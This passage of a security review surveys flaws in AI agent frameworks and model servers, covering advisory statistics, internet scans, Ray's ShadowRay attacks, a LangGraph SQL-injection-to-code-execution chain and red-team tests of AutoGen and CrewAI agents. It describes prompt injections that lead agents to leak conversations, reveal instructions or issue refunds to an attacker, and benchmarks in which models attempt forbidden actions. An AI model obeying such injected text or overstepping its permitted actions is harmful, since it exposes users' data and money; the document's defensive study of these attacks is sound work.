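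The team recorded 41 flaws in 12 agent frameworks, an average of 3.4 each. The average across all 77 projects was 6.9, and tools for monitoring and managing models averaged 11.3. This is weak evidence that agent frameworks are safer, because the averages leave out the 490 projects with no recorded flaws, some of which may never have been checked. Also, 348 of the 529 flaws came from huntr, so the distribution partly reflects which projects bounty hunters chose to examine.

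Shifat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from newer records. They searched the security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories covering 133 packages. They judged that 33 of the packages had little to do with language models, excluded the 35 advisories for those packages, and closely read a random sample of 100 from the rest.

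GitHub labels advisories with categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming mistakes. Code injection was the most common label among the 295 advisories, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code) had 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

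They then sorted the sample of 100 advisories by a list of ten risks in language-model applications, which describes how a flaw becomes dangerous in a working system. The list comes from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. Supply-chain risks appeared in 44 advisories, "excessive agency" (a model with more power to act than is safe) in 20, and prompt injection in 18. More than one risk applied to 37 advisories. In one recurring pattern, an attacker's prompt changes the arguments that a model passes to a tool, nothing checks them, and the tool runs the attacker's command. Running unchecked input is an old coding mistake, but in ordinary software an attacker could not have reached it by persuading a model.

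The two teams distinguish old flaws from new ones differently. Wang and colleagues would count this example as specific to language models, whereas Shifat and colleagues treat it as ordinary command injection reached by a new route. The 81.5% figure therefore depends on the definition used. But flaws specific to language models are a minority even under the broader definition, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that attackers could exploit most of the 221 flaws in that study without involving the model.

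### Scanning for vulnerable servers

Attackers could exploit 233 of the 529 flaws remotely, and these were spread over 21 projects. To estimate how many servers had them, Wang and colleagues used version fingerprinting:

1. They chose a feature that identifies each project's servers. An Ollama server returns the text "Ollama is running", a Langflow page has "Langflow" as its title, and Dify has a recognisable icon.
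2. They looked up these features in FOFA, a search engine that indexes servers on the internet, and got 353,211 results.
3. They sent a request to each result to see whether it was still online. Only 63,243 responded.
4. They read the version number, which many projects publish at a fixed address such as `/api/version`.
5. They compared that number with the affected versions listed in advisories.

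By this method, 28,870 of the 63,243 live services, or 45.6%, had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely.

Liu and colleagues attacked their 51 apps, but Wang and colleagues did not attack the servers, so their result shows only that a server reported a version number in an affected range. The operator may have switched off the vulnerable feature, put a login page in front of the server, or applied the fix without changing the version number. The advisories can also be wrong. For example, records disagree about which version of LangChain fixed PALChain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce both false positives and false negatives. Like a dependency scanner, it also misses problems that have no advisory, such as Langflow's automatic login, which had none at the time.

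Most of the vulnerable services came from a few projects:

| Project | Purpose | Vulnerable services | Share of all vulnerable services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Chat interface for language models | 12,097 | 41.9% |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 8,809 | 30.5% |
| Ollama | Runs models on the user's own hardware | 5,534 | 19.2% |
| RAGFlow | Answers questions from stored documents | 1,288 | 4.5% |
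| Gradio | Web pages for trying out models | 454 | 1.6% |
| The other 16 projects | Various | 688 | 2.4% |

Open WebUI, Dify and Ollama together account for 91.6%, and none of the three is known to have started as code for a research paper. If every Open WebUI operator had upgraded, the overall figure would have dropped from 45.6% to about 27%. Langflow, the tool in this group most relevant to agent prototypes, had 987 live servers, and the researchers classed at most 40 of them as vulnerable. The 45.6% figure is therefore very weak evidence about agent scaffolds that began in research.

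Libraries are harder to find in this way than programs with their own web server. An app built on LangChain or AutoGen has its own pages, which usually don't identify the library. Liu and colleagues had to search source code to find such apps. Wang and colleagues don't separate companies' products from servers that hobbyists or students left online, so the share of commercial services among the 28,870 is unknown.

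### How slowly operators upgrade

A single scan can't show whether operators eventually install a fix. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026, missing three days because of technical failures. Ollama has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but following the usual Docker instructions opens it to other machines, and many tutorials tell users to open it too.

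At most 16,821 servers were online on any one day, but 152,137 different addresses responded over the year. Xu and colleagues cite an industry report of more than 175,000 exposed servers. Counts that accumulate addresses over months can thus be about ten times the number online at once. FOFA's index probably accumulates addresses in the same way, which would explain why fewer than a fifth of its listed services responded to Wang and colleagues.

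For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version older than the fix. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses later ran a fixed version. The overall mix of versions improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software.

These percentages probably exaggerate how rarely operators upgrade. About a quarter of the addresses responded on only one day, and half on five days or fewer, which left little time to observe an upgrade. An operator who replaced an old cloud server with an updated one at a new address would also appear never to have upgraded. Still, 10.3% of addresses were online on at least 90 days, and the typical Ollama version remained in use somewhere for 114 days. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to other model-serving software, and agent frameworks differ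 from Ollama even more than that software does.

Operators usually have a fix to install. When Shifat and colleagues collected their data, 132 of the 162 advisories for packages on PyPI were marked as resolved. But attackers can be much faster than operators. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported attempts to exploit a flaw in PraisonAI, an agent framework, within four hours of its disclosure. PraisonAI included an old server program with authentication switched off by default, so anyone who could reach the server could start the agents' workflow.

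### Why PraisonAI has so many advisories

PraisonAI combines its own agents with AG2, the fork of AutoGen, and CrewAI, another agent framework. Its PyPI page, *PraisonAI*, describes it as "production-ready". In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, an analysis for the security company Safety, Costa counted 120 advisories for PraisonAI from the first half of 2026 in GitHub's database, the most of any Python project. LangChain and its related packages had six.

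PraisonAI has received more scrutiny than most projects, so its 120 advisories don't show that it is 20 times as dangerous as LangChain. GitHub published 38 of them on 18 June alone. Several of the reports follow the same format, tracing an attacker's input line by line through the code, and Costa infers that researchers were auditing the project systematically. According to an OSV entry, one person checked a new finding against 51 existing PraisonAI advisories to make sure it wasn't a duplicate.

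The number of recorded flaws, *R*, is roughly the number that exist, *N*, multiplied by the share that someone finds and reports, *p*:

*R* = *N* × *p*.

If one framework has 40 flaws and researchers report 5% of them, while another has 20 and they report 60%, the databases will show two flaws for the first and 12 for the second. Since nobody knows what share of a framework's flaws gets reported, the recorded counts can't show which of two frameworks is safer.

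Many of PraisonAI's flaws were serious, however. GitHub rated 83% of the 120 as high or critical. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonai package* describes a feature that asks for human approval on the chat service Discord before an agent uses a dangerous tool. The feature accepted any later message in the channel that looked like approval, such as "yes", even if the writer was answering a different question. According to the summaries, most of the flaws were in PraisonAI's own servers, chat bots and file tools. They are therefore poor evidence that PraisonAI inherited flaws from AutoGen, even though it partly descends from a research project.

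The total also varies by source and date. Costa's figure covers three package names, and the main package alone had 76 advisories. In July 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi* listed 67 for that package. Corgea, another security company, listed 100, including at least one entry marked as a duplicate. PraisonAI's JavaScript package has additional advisories.

Counting only CVE numbers would miss many advisories. Costa found that 20% of advisories for AI packages had no CVE number, compared with 10% for other Python packages. Advisories for AI projects other than PraisonAI rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from worse code, more code or more people looking for vulnerabilities.

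Costa reports that all 120 PraisonAI advisories name a fixed version, and reasonably treats this as a sign of active maintenance. But naming a fixed version doesn't guarantee that the flaw is gone. One advisory listed version 4.5.128 as fixing a flaw in AgentOS, PraisonAI's server for running agents. GitLab's *GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24* (2026) reports that this version, and the latest one at the time, still let anyone send messages to the agents without logging in.

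PraisonAI's developers added a check against SQL injection to one storage module but left 52 places in nine others unprotected. One method of escaping PraisonAI's Python sandbox worked despite the fixes for three earlier escapes. The databases don't entirely agree on fixes, as GitLab's entry for a flaw that let strangers run commands on the server lists no fixed version. The maintainers responded to the reports, but an operator who installed the recommended version could still have been exposed to some of the same problems.

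### Comparing research-born and product-born agents

To test whether research origins make agent software less safe, researchers would need to compare frameworks that began in research with frameworks that began as products. The two groups would have to be similar in age, size and number of users, and the same testers would have to examine both with equal effort. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

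The nearest is a test of web agents by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap Park*. They gave four agents up to 1,226 tasks involving harmful requests, prompt injections and deceptive websites, and recorded what each agent clicked and typed. The score is the percentage of attacks that failed. They describe one agent, SeeAct, as an academic prototype, and selected the other three as popular, actively maintained open-source projects. With the same model, GPT-4o, the scores were:

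| Agent | How the researchers selected it | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Popular open-source project | 77.4% |
| SeeAct | Academic prototype | 76.0% |
| Browser Use (text version) | Popular open-source project | 72.3% |
| Skyvern | Popular open-source project | 61.7% |

The academic prototype did better than two of the three popular projects. But one prototype can't represent research code in general, and the researchers didn't set out to compare agents by origin. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the choice of agent, since SeeAct's score fell to 60.4% when it ran on Qwen-VL-Max instead. The test didn't cover flaws in the agents' own code, such as a missing login, so an agent that resisted every deceptive website could still run on a server that anyone can control.

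The databases and scans show only that agent software mostly has kinds of flaw programmers have known about for years, and that many operators have not installed fixes that already exist. Research origins may make either problem worse, but Open WebUI and Dify have both problems and did not start as research prototypes.

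## How maintainers answer reports of flaws

PraisonAI's maintainers answered the reports they received, but some of their fixes didn't work. Shen and colleagues measured how common this is among popular agent projects. For each of the 221 flaws they studied, they recorded how the maintainers reacted, what remedy the maintainers chose and whether an attacker could still exploit the flaw afterwards. They also collected the reasons some maintainers gave for not fixing a flaw.

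### How the study followed each flaw

The researchers searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 results with the most stars, and added projects from two popular lists of agents. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars, and software that wasn't an agent application. That left 123 projects, and they kept the 50 with the most stars. They used "application" loosely, since the 50 include frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex.

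They then looked for flaws in the CVE catalogue, in GitHub security advisories, and in GitHub issues that mention "security" or "vulnerability". They included issues because developers sometimes fix a flaw quietly and never enter it in a database. The catalogue's own categories were too unreliable to use directly. One code injection flaw, for example, was labelled as missing authorisation. The team therefore sorted all 221 flaws by hand into 14 types.

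They also coded the maintainers' reactions by hand. A remedy within 60 days counted as high priority, and a later one as low priority. "Responsive but unmitigated" meant maintainers admitted a risk but did nothing about it. "No response" covered reports that maintainers ignored and reports that they disputed, even if they wrote a long reply.

### The results

| Result | Flaws |
|---|---|
| **Maintainers attempted a remedy** | **159** |
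| No longer exploitable | 104 |
| Exploitable only if the user configures the software badly | 12 |
| Still exploitable | 43 |
| **Maintainers attempted no remedy** | **62** |
| Ignored or disputed the report | 52 |
| Admitted a risk but took no action | 10 |
| **Total** | **221** |

Shen and colleagues count the 104 closed flaws and the 12 that depend on configuration as effectively remedied, which is 116 of 159 attempts (73%). The other 43 attempts failed and another 62 flaws had no remedy, so 105 flaws, or 47.5% of the total, had no effective remedy.

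Maintainers who acted were usually quick. The median time to a remedy was 11 days, a quarter of remedies took two days or less, and 133 of the 159 came within 60 days. These times are evidence against general neglect. The median leaves out the 62 flaws that maintainers never addressed and includes remedies that failed. But even if we count those 62 as slower than all the others, the median for all 221 flaws is between 11 and 50 days.

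Attempted fixes failed much more often for flaws in which the scaffold passes the model's output straight to a tool. Of these 52 flaws, 24 (46%) were still exploitable after an attempted fix, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%). Maintainers seem to be fairly good at repairing the flaws that agents share with ordinary web software, but they have much more trouble when the dangerous input comes from the model.

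The 50 projects are among the most popular of their kind and probably have more maintainers than a typical research prototype, so repairs in other projects may be slower. The researchers saw only public reports, so they would have missed flaws that maintainers fixed without telling anyone and private reports that maintainers ignored. They also don't compare projects that began in research with projects that began as products, or report how often two people classifying the same case agreed.

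Shen and colleagues chose the 60-day threshold themselves and acknowledge that others might choose differently. The threshold affects only whether a remedy counts as quick or slow, not the number of failures. A 50-day threshold would have moved about 14 cases from quick to slow.

### Warnings and experimental packages

In 25 cases, the maintainers published a security warning, and in 12 they moved the risky code to an experimental package and disclaimed responsibility for its security. LangChain moved PALChain this way, and LlamaIndex has also used this approach. For 17 of the 43 remedies that failed, the maintainers had only published a warning or moved the code.

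These 17 flaws remained exploitable because the code itself stayed the same, as it did with PALChain. Fewer people may have run it without knowing the risk, but Shen and colleagues didn't measure that. Putting such code in a separate package probably prevents more unwitting use than a warning does, because a developer has to install the package by name but can easily miss a paragraph in the documentation.

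The 73% success rate depends partly on counting warnings and moves as attempted remedies. Excluding the 17 failures that involved nothing else raises the rate to 82% (116 of 142 attempts). It also raises the number of flaws that maintainers left in place without trying to fix the code from 62 to at least 79.

### Running code as the purpose of the software

Shen and colleagues quote developers from four projects (MetaGPT, Langflow, LlamaIndex and LangChain) on why they didn't fix a flaw or doubted that they could. Comments from four projects can't show what most maintainers think, but the same arguments come up in other disputes.

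MetaGPT, an agent application that writes software, has to run its programs to test them. When someone reported that an attacker could use this to run code (CVE-2024-23750), a developer replied that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality". Shen and colleagues give the example of a system cleanup tool, which MetaGPT couldn't test properly if it blocked every file deletion.

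This is a good reason to run the code, but not to run it next to the user's own files. Inside a container, the cleanup tool could delete files that nobody needs. Many projects offer a container as an option, but the remedy included an isolated environment for only two flaws in the study.

Shen and colleagues point out that isolation has drawbacks. A service with millions of users can't realistically start a new container for every session, and someone has to decide whether the code inside may use the internet. A container also doesn't help an agent whose job is to make lasting changes to a real database. These objections are strong for some products but weaker for a tool that tests newly written programs, because the results are usually disposable.

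### Filters and sandboxes that attackers can get around

A Langflow developer argued that it wasn't worth securing a component that ran Python code (CVE-2024-42835). The developer wrote that even a sandbox would not be enough, because "there are too many ways to escape it". LlamaIndex's maintainers said something similar about the tool that an attacker could use to delete a database table: "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL".

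After researchers had bypassed PALChain's filter more than once, a LangChain developer conceded that filters of this type, which list forbidden operations, were "impossible to guarantee". A filter can instead list the few operations it allows. Shen and colleagues think this would make an agent less useful and less competitive, although Semantic Kernel's hotel search could work with such a filter.

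Filters also work better than these comments suggest. They were the most common remedy in the study, used in 93 cases, and failed in 24 of them. Most of the filters that worked probably dealt with ordinary flaws, such as unsafe file paths, for which a developer can write a precise rule. Where no precise rule exists, an imperfect sandbox still forces the attacker to find a second flaw.

One simpler way to limit the damage from LlamaIndex's database tool is to give it a read-only account, since it has to read the database to answer questions but doesn't have to delete anything. That would have saved the table, although an attacker might still have read private records.

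Some SQL flaws don't involve the model's judgement. Another LlamaIndex component searched documents stored in DuckDB, a small database program, and inserted the user's search text directly into an SQL command (CVE-2024-11958). An attacker could add commands, install an extension that runs programs, and take over the server. The standard defence against SQL injection should work here. LlamaIndex's maintainers cited a policy under which SQL flaws generally don't qualify for a reward or a CVE number. This flaw did get a number, but such a broad rule risks treating a fixable mistake as an unavoidable feature.

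### What the deploying developer is supposed to know

LlamaIndex's maintainers wrote that developers who build on the tool must "use this feature safely and understand the risks". The Langflow developer likewise expected administrators to know the danger and not let clients run code. They have a point, because a framework's maintainer can't know whether an application will serve one analyst or the general public, or what its database contains.

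But Langflow by default made every visitor an administrator. To follow the developer's advice, an administrator first had to find and change that setting. Shen and colleagues doubt that users generally have the expertise to configure such software safely, but did not test this.

Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that researchers at the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 publicly accessible servers running LiteLLM, the language-model gateway that attackers had compromised in March. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The share among all LiteLLM servers may be lower, since the scan would have missed those on private networks.

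Shriki also reports that LiteLLM's MCP connection accepted any made-up token as valid (CVE-2026-59822), so a better key would not have protected even a careful operator. The researchers confirmed that hundreds of public servers were exploitable. Developers can't account for such a flaw in their deployments until someone publishes it. Maintainers who expect developers to manage the risks therefore have a particular reason to support CVE entries, which scanners use to send alerts.

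### Ray's missing login

Ray's developers argued in more detail that the behaviour reported as a flaw was intended. Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, came from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of its creators founded Anyscale, which sells a hosted version. The PyTorch Foundation (2025) took on the open-source project that October. Ray isn't an agent scaffold, but companies use it to train and run models, and its defaults created the same problem as Langflow's.

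In November 2023, Bishop Fox (2023) and other security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over the network could submit any program as a job.

In Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company denied that this was a vulnerability or even a bug. Its argument went as follows:

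1. Ray's purpose is to run whatever code its users submit.
2. Someone who can reach the dashboard can already run code by submitting a job, so a trick that achieves the same thing gives them no new power.
3. The security boundary must therefore lie outside the group of machines running Ray, and operators must keep untrusted machines out.

Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on "the facade of security" instead of isolating their machines. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release.

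The argument holds if operators know where the boundary is and keep strangers outside it. Oligo Security found that they often did not. Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged people to open the dashboard to every network interface. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs. Anyscale reasonably worried that a login would create false confidence, since it is no substitute for isolation, but without one, operators who had failed to isolate their machines had no protection.

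The catalogue marked the entry as "disputed" because Anyscale objected. The CVE programme uses this label without deciding who is right. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the US government's record of the flaw, includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. The record also classifies the missing login as server-side request forgery, which is a different flaw. Bishop Fox had accidentally swapped the two flaws' CVE numbers and corrected them on 4 December 2023, so the wrong classification may be left over from that mistake.

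### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting the missing login for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters (groups of machines that run Ray together) and used many to mine cryptocurrency. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

Oligo could see in Ray's history of submitted jobs that attackers had copied password files and opened connections that gave them control of the machines. The compromised clusters also contained credentials for production databases, Slack workspaces and Stripe payment accounts. It is less clear how many of these credentials the attackers used. According to TechTarget, Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. That doesn't contradict Oligo's account, because victims may not have noticed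 the attacks.

The oldest connection Oligo found dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE entry appeared. The dispute therefore can't have caused the first attacks, but it probably made later ones harder to prevent. Many scanners ignore disputed entries, and the OSV database had no entry for this flaw at the time. Anyscale relied on operators to protect their own networks, but many operators would have received no alert.

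*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. They submitted a job that made vulnerable servers contact them, then used Ray's scheduler to run a mining program on every machine in a cluster. They limited the program to about 60% of the processing power to avoid attracting attention, and used scripts to shut down rival miners. Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, and within days the attackers were using GitHub instead.

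Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Some were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the total is not a count of victims. They also observe that the attackers used Ray's features as designed. Anyscale had described the software accurately, but people were running it in places where it was not safe.

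### How Ray got a login

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, offered an optional login based on a secret token. On the same day, the security company VulnCheck submitted a CVE entry because the login was off by default. The CVE programme rejected the entry within a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the report did not describe a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the existing entry. How a maintainer defines its software's intended use can therefore determine whether an unsafe default is listed as a flaw in the CVE catalogue.

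In August 2026, CISA listed another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, as exploited. A hostile web page could run commands on a developer's laptop if Ray was running there. Ray rejected requests that named a web browser as the sender, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that name. The attackers also had to make the browser treat the hostile site and the local Ray program as the same site.

Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, wrote for Anyscale that running submitted code "is what Ray is for", but accepted that this was a vulnerability. This fits the company's earlier position, since the web page was outside the boundary. However, Saglam also explained that a token would have stopped the attack, so the login was a real defence, although Anyscale had once feared it would be a facade. Ray version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and by then Anyscale was working to turn the login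 on by default.

By mid-November 2026, Ray's documentation said that version 2.59 requires a login by default for some clusters on a single machine. One common command for starting a cluster still works without a login if the user hasn't created a token, but it gives a warning. According to the documentation for version 2.61, that version requires a login by default for every cluster, and the same command fails if there is no token. Operators can still turn the login off, in which case Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

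These defaults don't protect clusters that run older versions. In late October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still listed the original CVE as disputed, with a severity score of 9.8.

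## Security experiments across frameworks

Maintainers of Ray, Langflow and LlamaIndex have all argued that the people who deploy their software are responsible for much of its safety. Several research teams have run experiments that help test this claim. Some built the same application on two frameworks and attacked both, and others searched the frameworks themselves for flaws. The flaws can usefully be divided by who can remove them. A flaw lies in the framework if the maintainers could remove it for everyone by changing their code, and in how the integrator used the framework if removing it takes knowledge that only the integrator has, such as which customer owns which account.

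### One application built twice

In May 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant twice, once with AutoGen and once with CrewAI. Both versions had the same instructions, language models and tools. One agent talked to the customer and passed work to two others, a news agent and a stock agent. The news agent could search the web and read pages. The stock agent could query and change a database of portfolios, look up share prices, and run Python code to draw charts.

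The researchers tried nine attacks on each version:

- Three made the agents reveal who the other agents were, what instructions they had or how their tools worked.
- One used the web reader to fetch a page from a private network.
- Two used the code interpreter, either to read credential files that someone had shared with its container by mistake or to obtain the access token that a cloud provider gives to a virtual machine.
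- Two used the database tools, through SQL injection or by asking for another customer's transaction.
- One used instructions hidden on a web page to make the assistant send the customer's conversation to the attacker.

Unit 42 concluded that most of these weaknesses did not depend on the framework. It attributed them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and wrote that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen was inherently vulnerable.

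The request for another customer's transaction is the best evidence for this. A plainly worded request with someone else's transaction number was enough. The tool returned the record without checking who owned it, and neither framework had any information about ownership.

Several of the other attacks were likely to give the same result in both versions, because both used the same tools, including a web reader from CrewAI, and would share any weakness in them. The test shows that neither framework stopped attacks on weak tools, but Unit 42 was not looking for flaws in the frameworks' own code. Unit 42 also gives no success rates, so the attacks may have succeeded more often on one framework than on the other. The article recommends products that Palo Alto Networks sells to filter what agents read and write.

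Some of the misconfiguration comes from the frameworks' developers, as with Langflow's automatic login. Unit 42 observes that most frameworks run code in containers, but that the default settings are often not strict enough.

### How often the agents refused

Nguyen and Husain (2025) did count successful attacks in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*. They built a mock university information system on the same two frameworks, with seven specialised agents for matters such as grades, fees and course registration. They tried 13 attacks, many similar to Unit 42's, on each framework with each of five models, for a total of 130 tests.

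| Model | Attacks refused with AutoGen (of 13) | Attacks refused with CrewAI (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 |
| **All models** | **34 of 65 (52.3%)** | **20 of 65 (30.8%)** |

The frameworks differed by 21.5 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by less than eight. Every attack that succeeded with AutoGen also succeeded with CrewAI on the same model, and another 14 succeeded only with CrewAI. Chance alone would normally produce a few differences in the opposite direction, so the two systems probably behaved differently. But ten of the 14 came from Grok 2 and Nova Pro, and the difference was small for the other models.

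The refusal rates measure what the agents tried to do, not necessarily what an attacker would have gained. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted it, even if another safeguard blocked it. Their database tools used the standard defence against SQL injection, so the four "successful" SQL attacks may not have extracted anything. Seven of the 13 attacks were only requests for information about the agents and their tools. Another was a request for legitimate student data, intended as a baseline. Leaving it out barely changes the result (51.7% against 30.0%).

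Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because its agents pass on the full conversation and must explicitly decide to hand over a task, which gives the model more chances to notice an attack. In CrewAI, a central agent often rewords the task before delegating it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one feature at a time. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones might narrow or widen the gap.

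These results are compatible with Unit 42's, because the same attacks can work on both frameworks and still work more often on one. Nguyen and Husain also credit Unit 42 with showing that GPT-4o, as an agent, carried out attacks that it refused as a chatbot, but Unit 42's article reports no such comparison.

### Flaws inside six frameworks

The security company Check Point looked for flaws in the frameworks' own code. Its researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented their results at the Black Hat USA security conference on 5 August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that they had disclosed eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) after a year of research. CrewAI and AutoGen are the two frameworks that Unit 42 had cleared.

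In Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal spoke of 21 reported findings and 12 CVE numbers, and included work on the internet company Cloudflare. At least two of the eleven flaws had no CVE number at the time of the conference, so the 12 CVE numbers must cover a different set of flaws from those eleven.

According to Tal, most of the flaws were familiar types and simple to fix, for instance by adding a missing check. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research note that earlier research focused on open-source agents and frameworks, and that it is unclear whether proprietary agents do better.

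CrewAI inherited one of its flaws from an older library, which it used to extract text from PDFs. Tal thinks CrewAI's developers didn't realise that the function they called also processed images, fonts and compressed data, using vulnerable code that he dates to 2005. An attacker could exploit the flaw by getting an agent to open a malicious document, even if the integrator had configured everything correctly.

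Microsoft Agent Framework saves an agent's state so that a user can go back to an earlier point in a session. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), citing a report in The Register, describes how a prompt injection in one user's session could put harmful data into the saved state. When another user rewound a session, the framework loaded that data and ran the attacker's code on the server. Check Point, an outside company, found this serious flaw before version 1.0. Microsoft fixed it and paid a $10,000 bounty. It issued no CVE because the framework was not yet generally available, although Microsoft had announced the preview with a list of early adopters.

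Google at first disputed the report about ADK. The kit included an assistant for developers that could write files, and Check Point described how an attacker could use it to run Python code and read the credentials available to the program. Google later made changes and paid $3,133.70, again according to morphic's account of The Register's report. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, adds that the assistant required no login and that Google's own command for deploying an agent also put the assistant online. That article is machine-written and therefore weaker evidence. If it is correct, an integrator could have followed the official procedure and still given strangers access to the server.

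Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws and paid for the reports, but published no CVE or advisory. Tal said the company cited project policy. The affected software is also available as an npm package for people who run it themselves. A dependency scanner would not alert anyone who had pinned an older version, and Tal said the release notes didn't mention the flaws either.

### LangGraph's saved memory

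The most detailed public account of this research concerns LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents that keep their state over many steps. A component called a checkpointer saves the state after each step. In Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, two flaws combine to allow remote code execution:

1. An application lets a user search the saved states with a filter, such as a field called "user_id" with the value "alice".
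2. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer sent the value to the database separately, as the standard defence requires. But it inserted the name of the field directly into the SQL command.
3. An attacker who controlled the field's name could therefore change the command and make the database return a saved state that had never existed.
4. LangGraph rebuilt Python objects from whatever the database returned. The data could name a function to call and the argument to give it, so loading an invented state could run a command on the server.

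Most attackers can't write to the database, so the second flaw alone would be of little use to them. The SQL flaw let them put the invented state in the search results instead. A third flaw allowed a similar injection through the checkpointer for Redis, another database.

Porat reported all three on 19 November 2025. The severity scores below come from The Hacker News (2026), and the release dates from Porat.

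| Flaw | Severity | Fix released | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644: SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer | 7.3 | 10 December 2025 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-27022: injection in the Redis checkpointer | 6.5 | 20 February 2026 | 93 |
| CVE-2026-28277: unsafe loading of saved states | 6.8 | 5 March 2026 | 106 |

None of these scores is in the critical range, which starts at 9, yet Check Point calls the combination critical. Each score describes one flaw by itself, so a team that fixes only critical flaws immediately might have left this combination in place.

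The attack also works only if the integrator runs LangGraph on its own servers, uses the SQLite checkpointer, and lets users control the filter in the function that retrieves past states. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. The attack is therefore much less general than one might assume from LangGraph's downloads, which number about 50 million a month. However, Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so unless the integrator adds one, an attacker may not need an account. Letting users search their own history is also an ordinary thing to do, and an integrator would not expect the name of a search field to be dangerous.

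LangGraph's maintainers took a milder view of the loading flaw. Their advisory, published on 5 March 2026 according to GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), calls it a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue", because an attacker first needs to be able to alter saved states. According to GitLab's copy, the maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments. But Porat had reported both flaws to them on the same day, and the SQL flaw provided such a way. By March, a fix for the SQL flaw had been available for almost three months, so the statement was reasonable for deployments that had installed the fix but misleading for any that had not.

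Two findings suggest that LangGraph's storage code needed a wider review. Porat found other places where the code put values directly into SQL commands, including in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, and helped LangChain correct them. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) described unsafe loading in a second data format that could lead to code execution, although Porat had written a month earlier that this format did not. Other researchers had independently found the SQL flaw and the first loading flaw in late 2025, which suggests that a capable attacker could have found them too.

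### Permission for each tool call

A framework without coding mistakes can still lack a check that its users expect. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service, to see what happens after a model requests a tool. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed, given its amount, recipient or account number.

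Suppose a support agent is allowed to issue refunds. A customer's email contains hidden instructions, and the model requests a refund to the attacker's account. The framework confirms that the agent has a refund tool, may check the request's format, and then runs the tool. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like the browsing agent in AutoJack. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account, standing in for a manipulated model's output. LangChain carried it out in a simulated payment system. A test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

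Models make such requests fairly often. In a related benchmark of 27 models, the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The attempts took place in a sandbox, so these rates don't measure successful theft. One author wrote all the scenarios, and each consisted of a single exchange.

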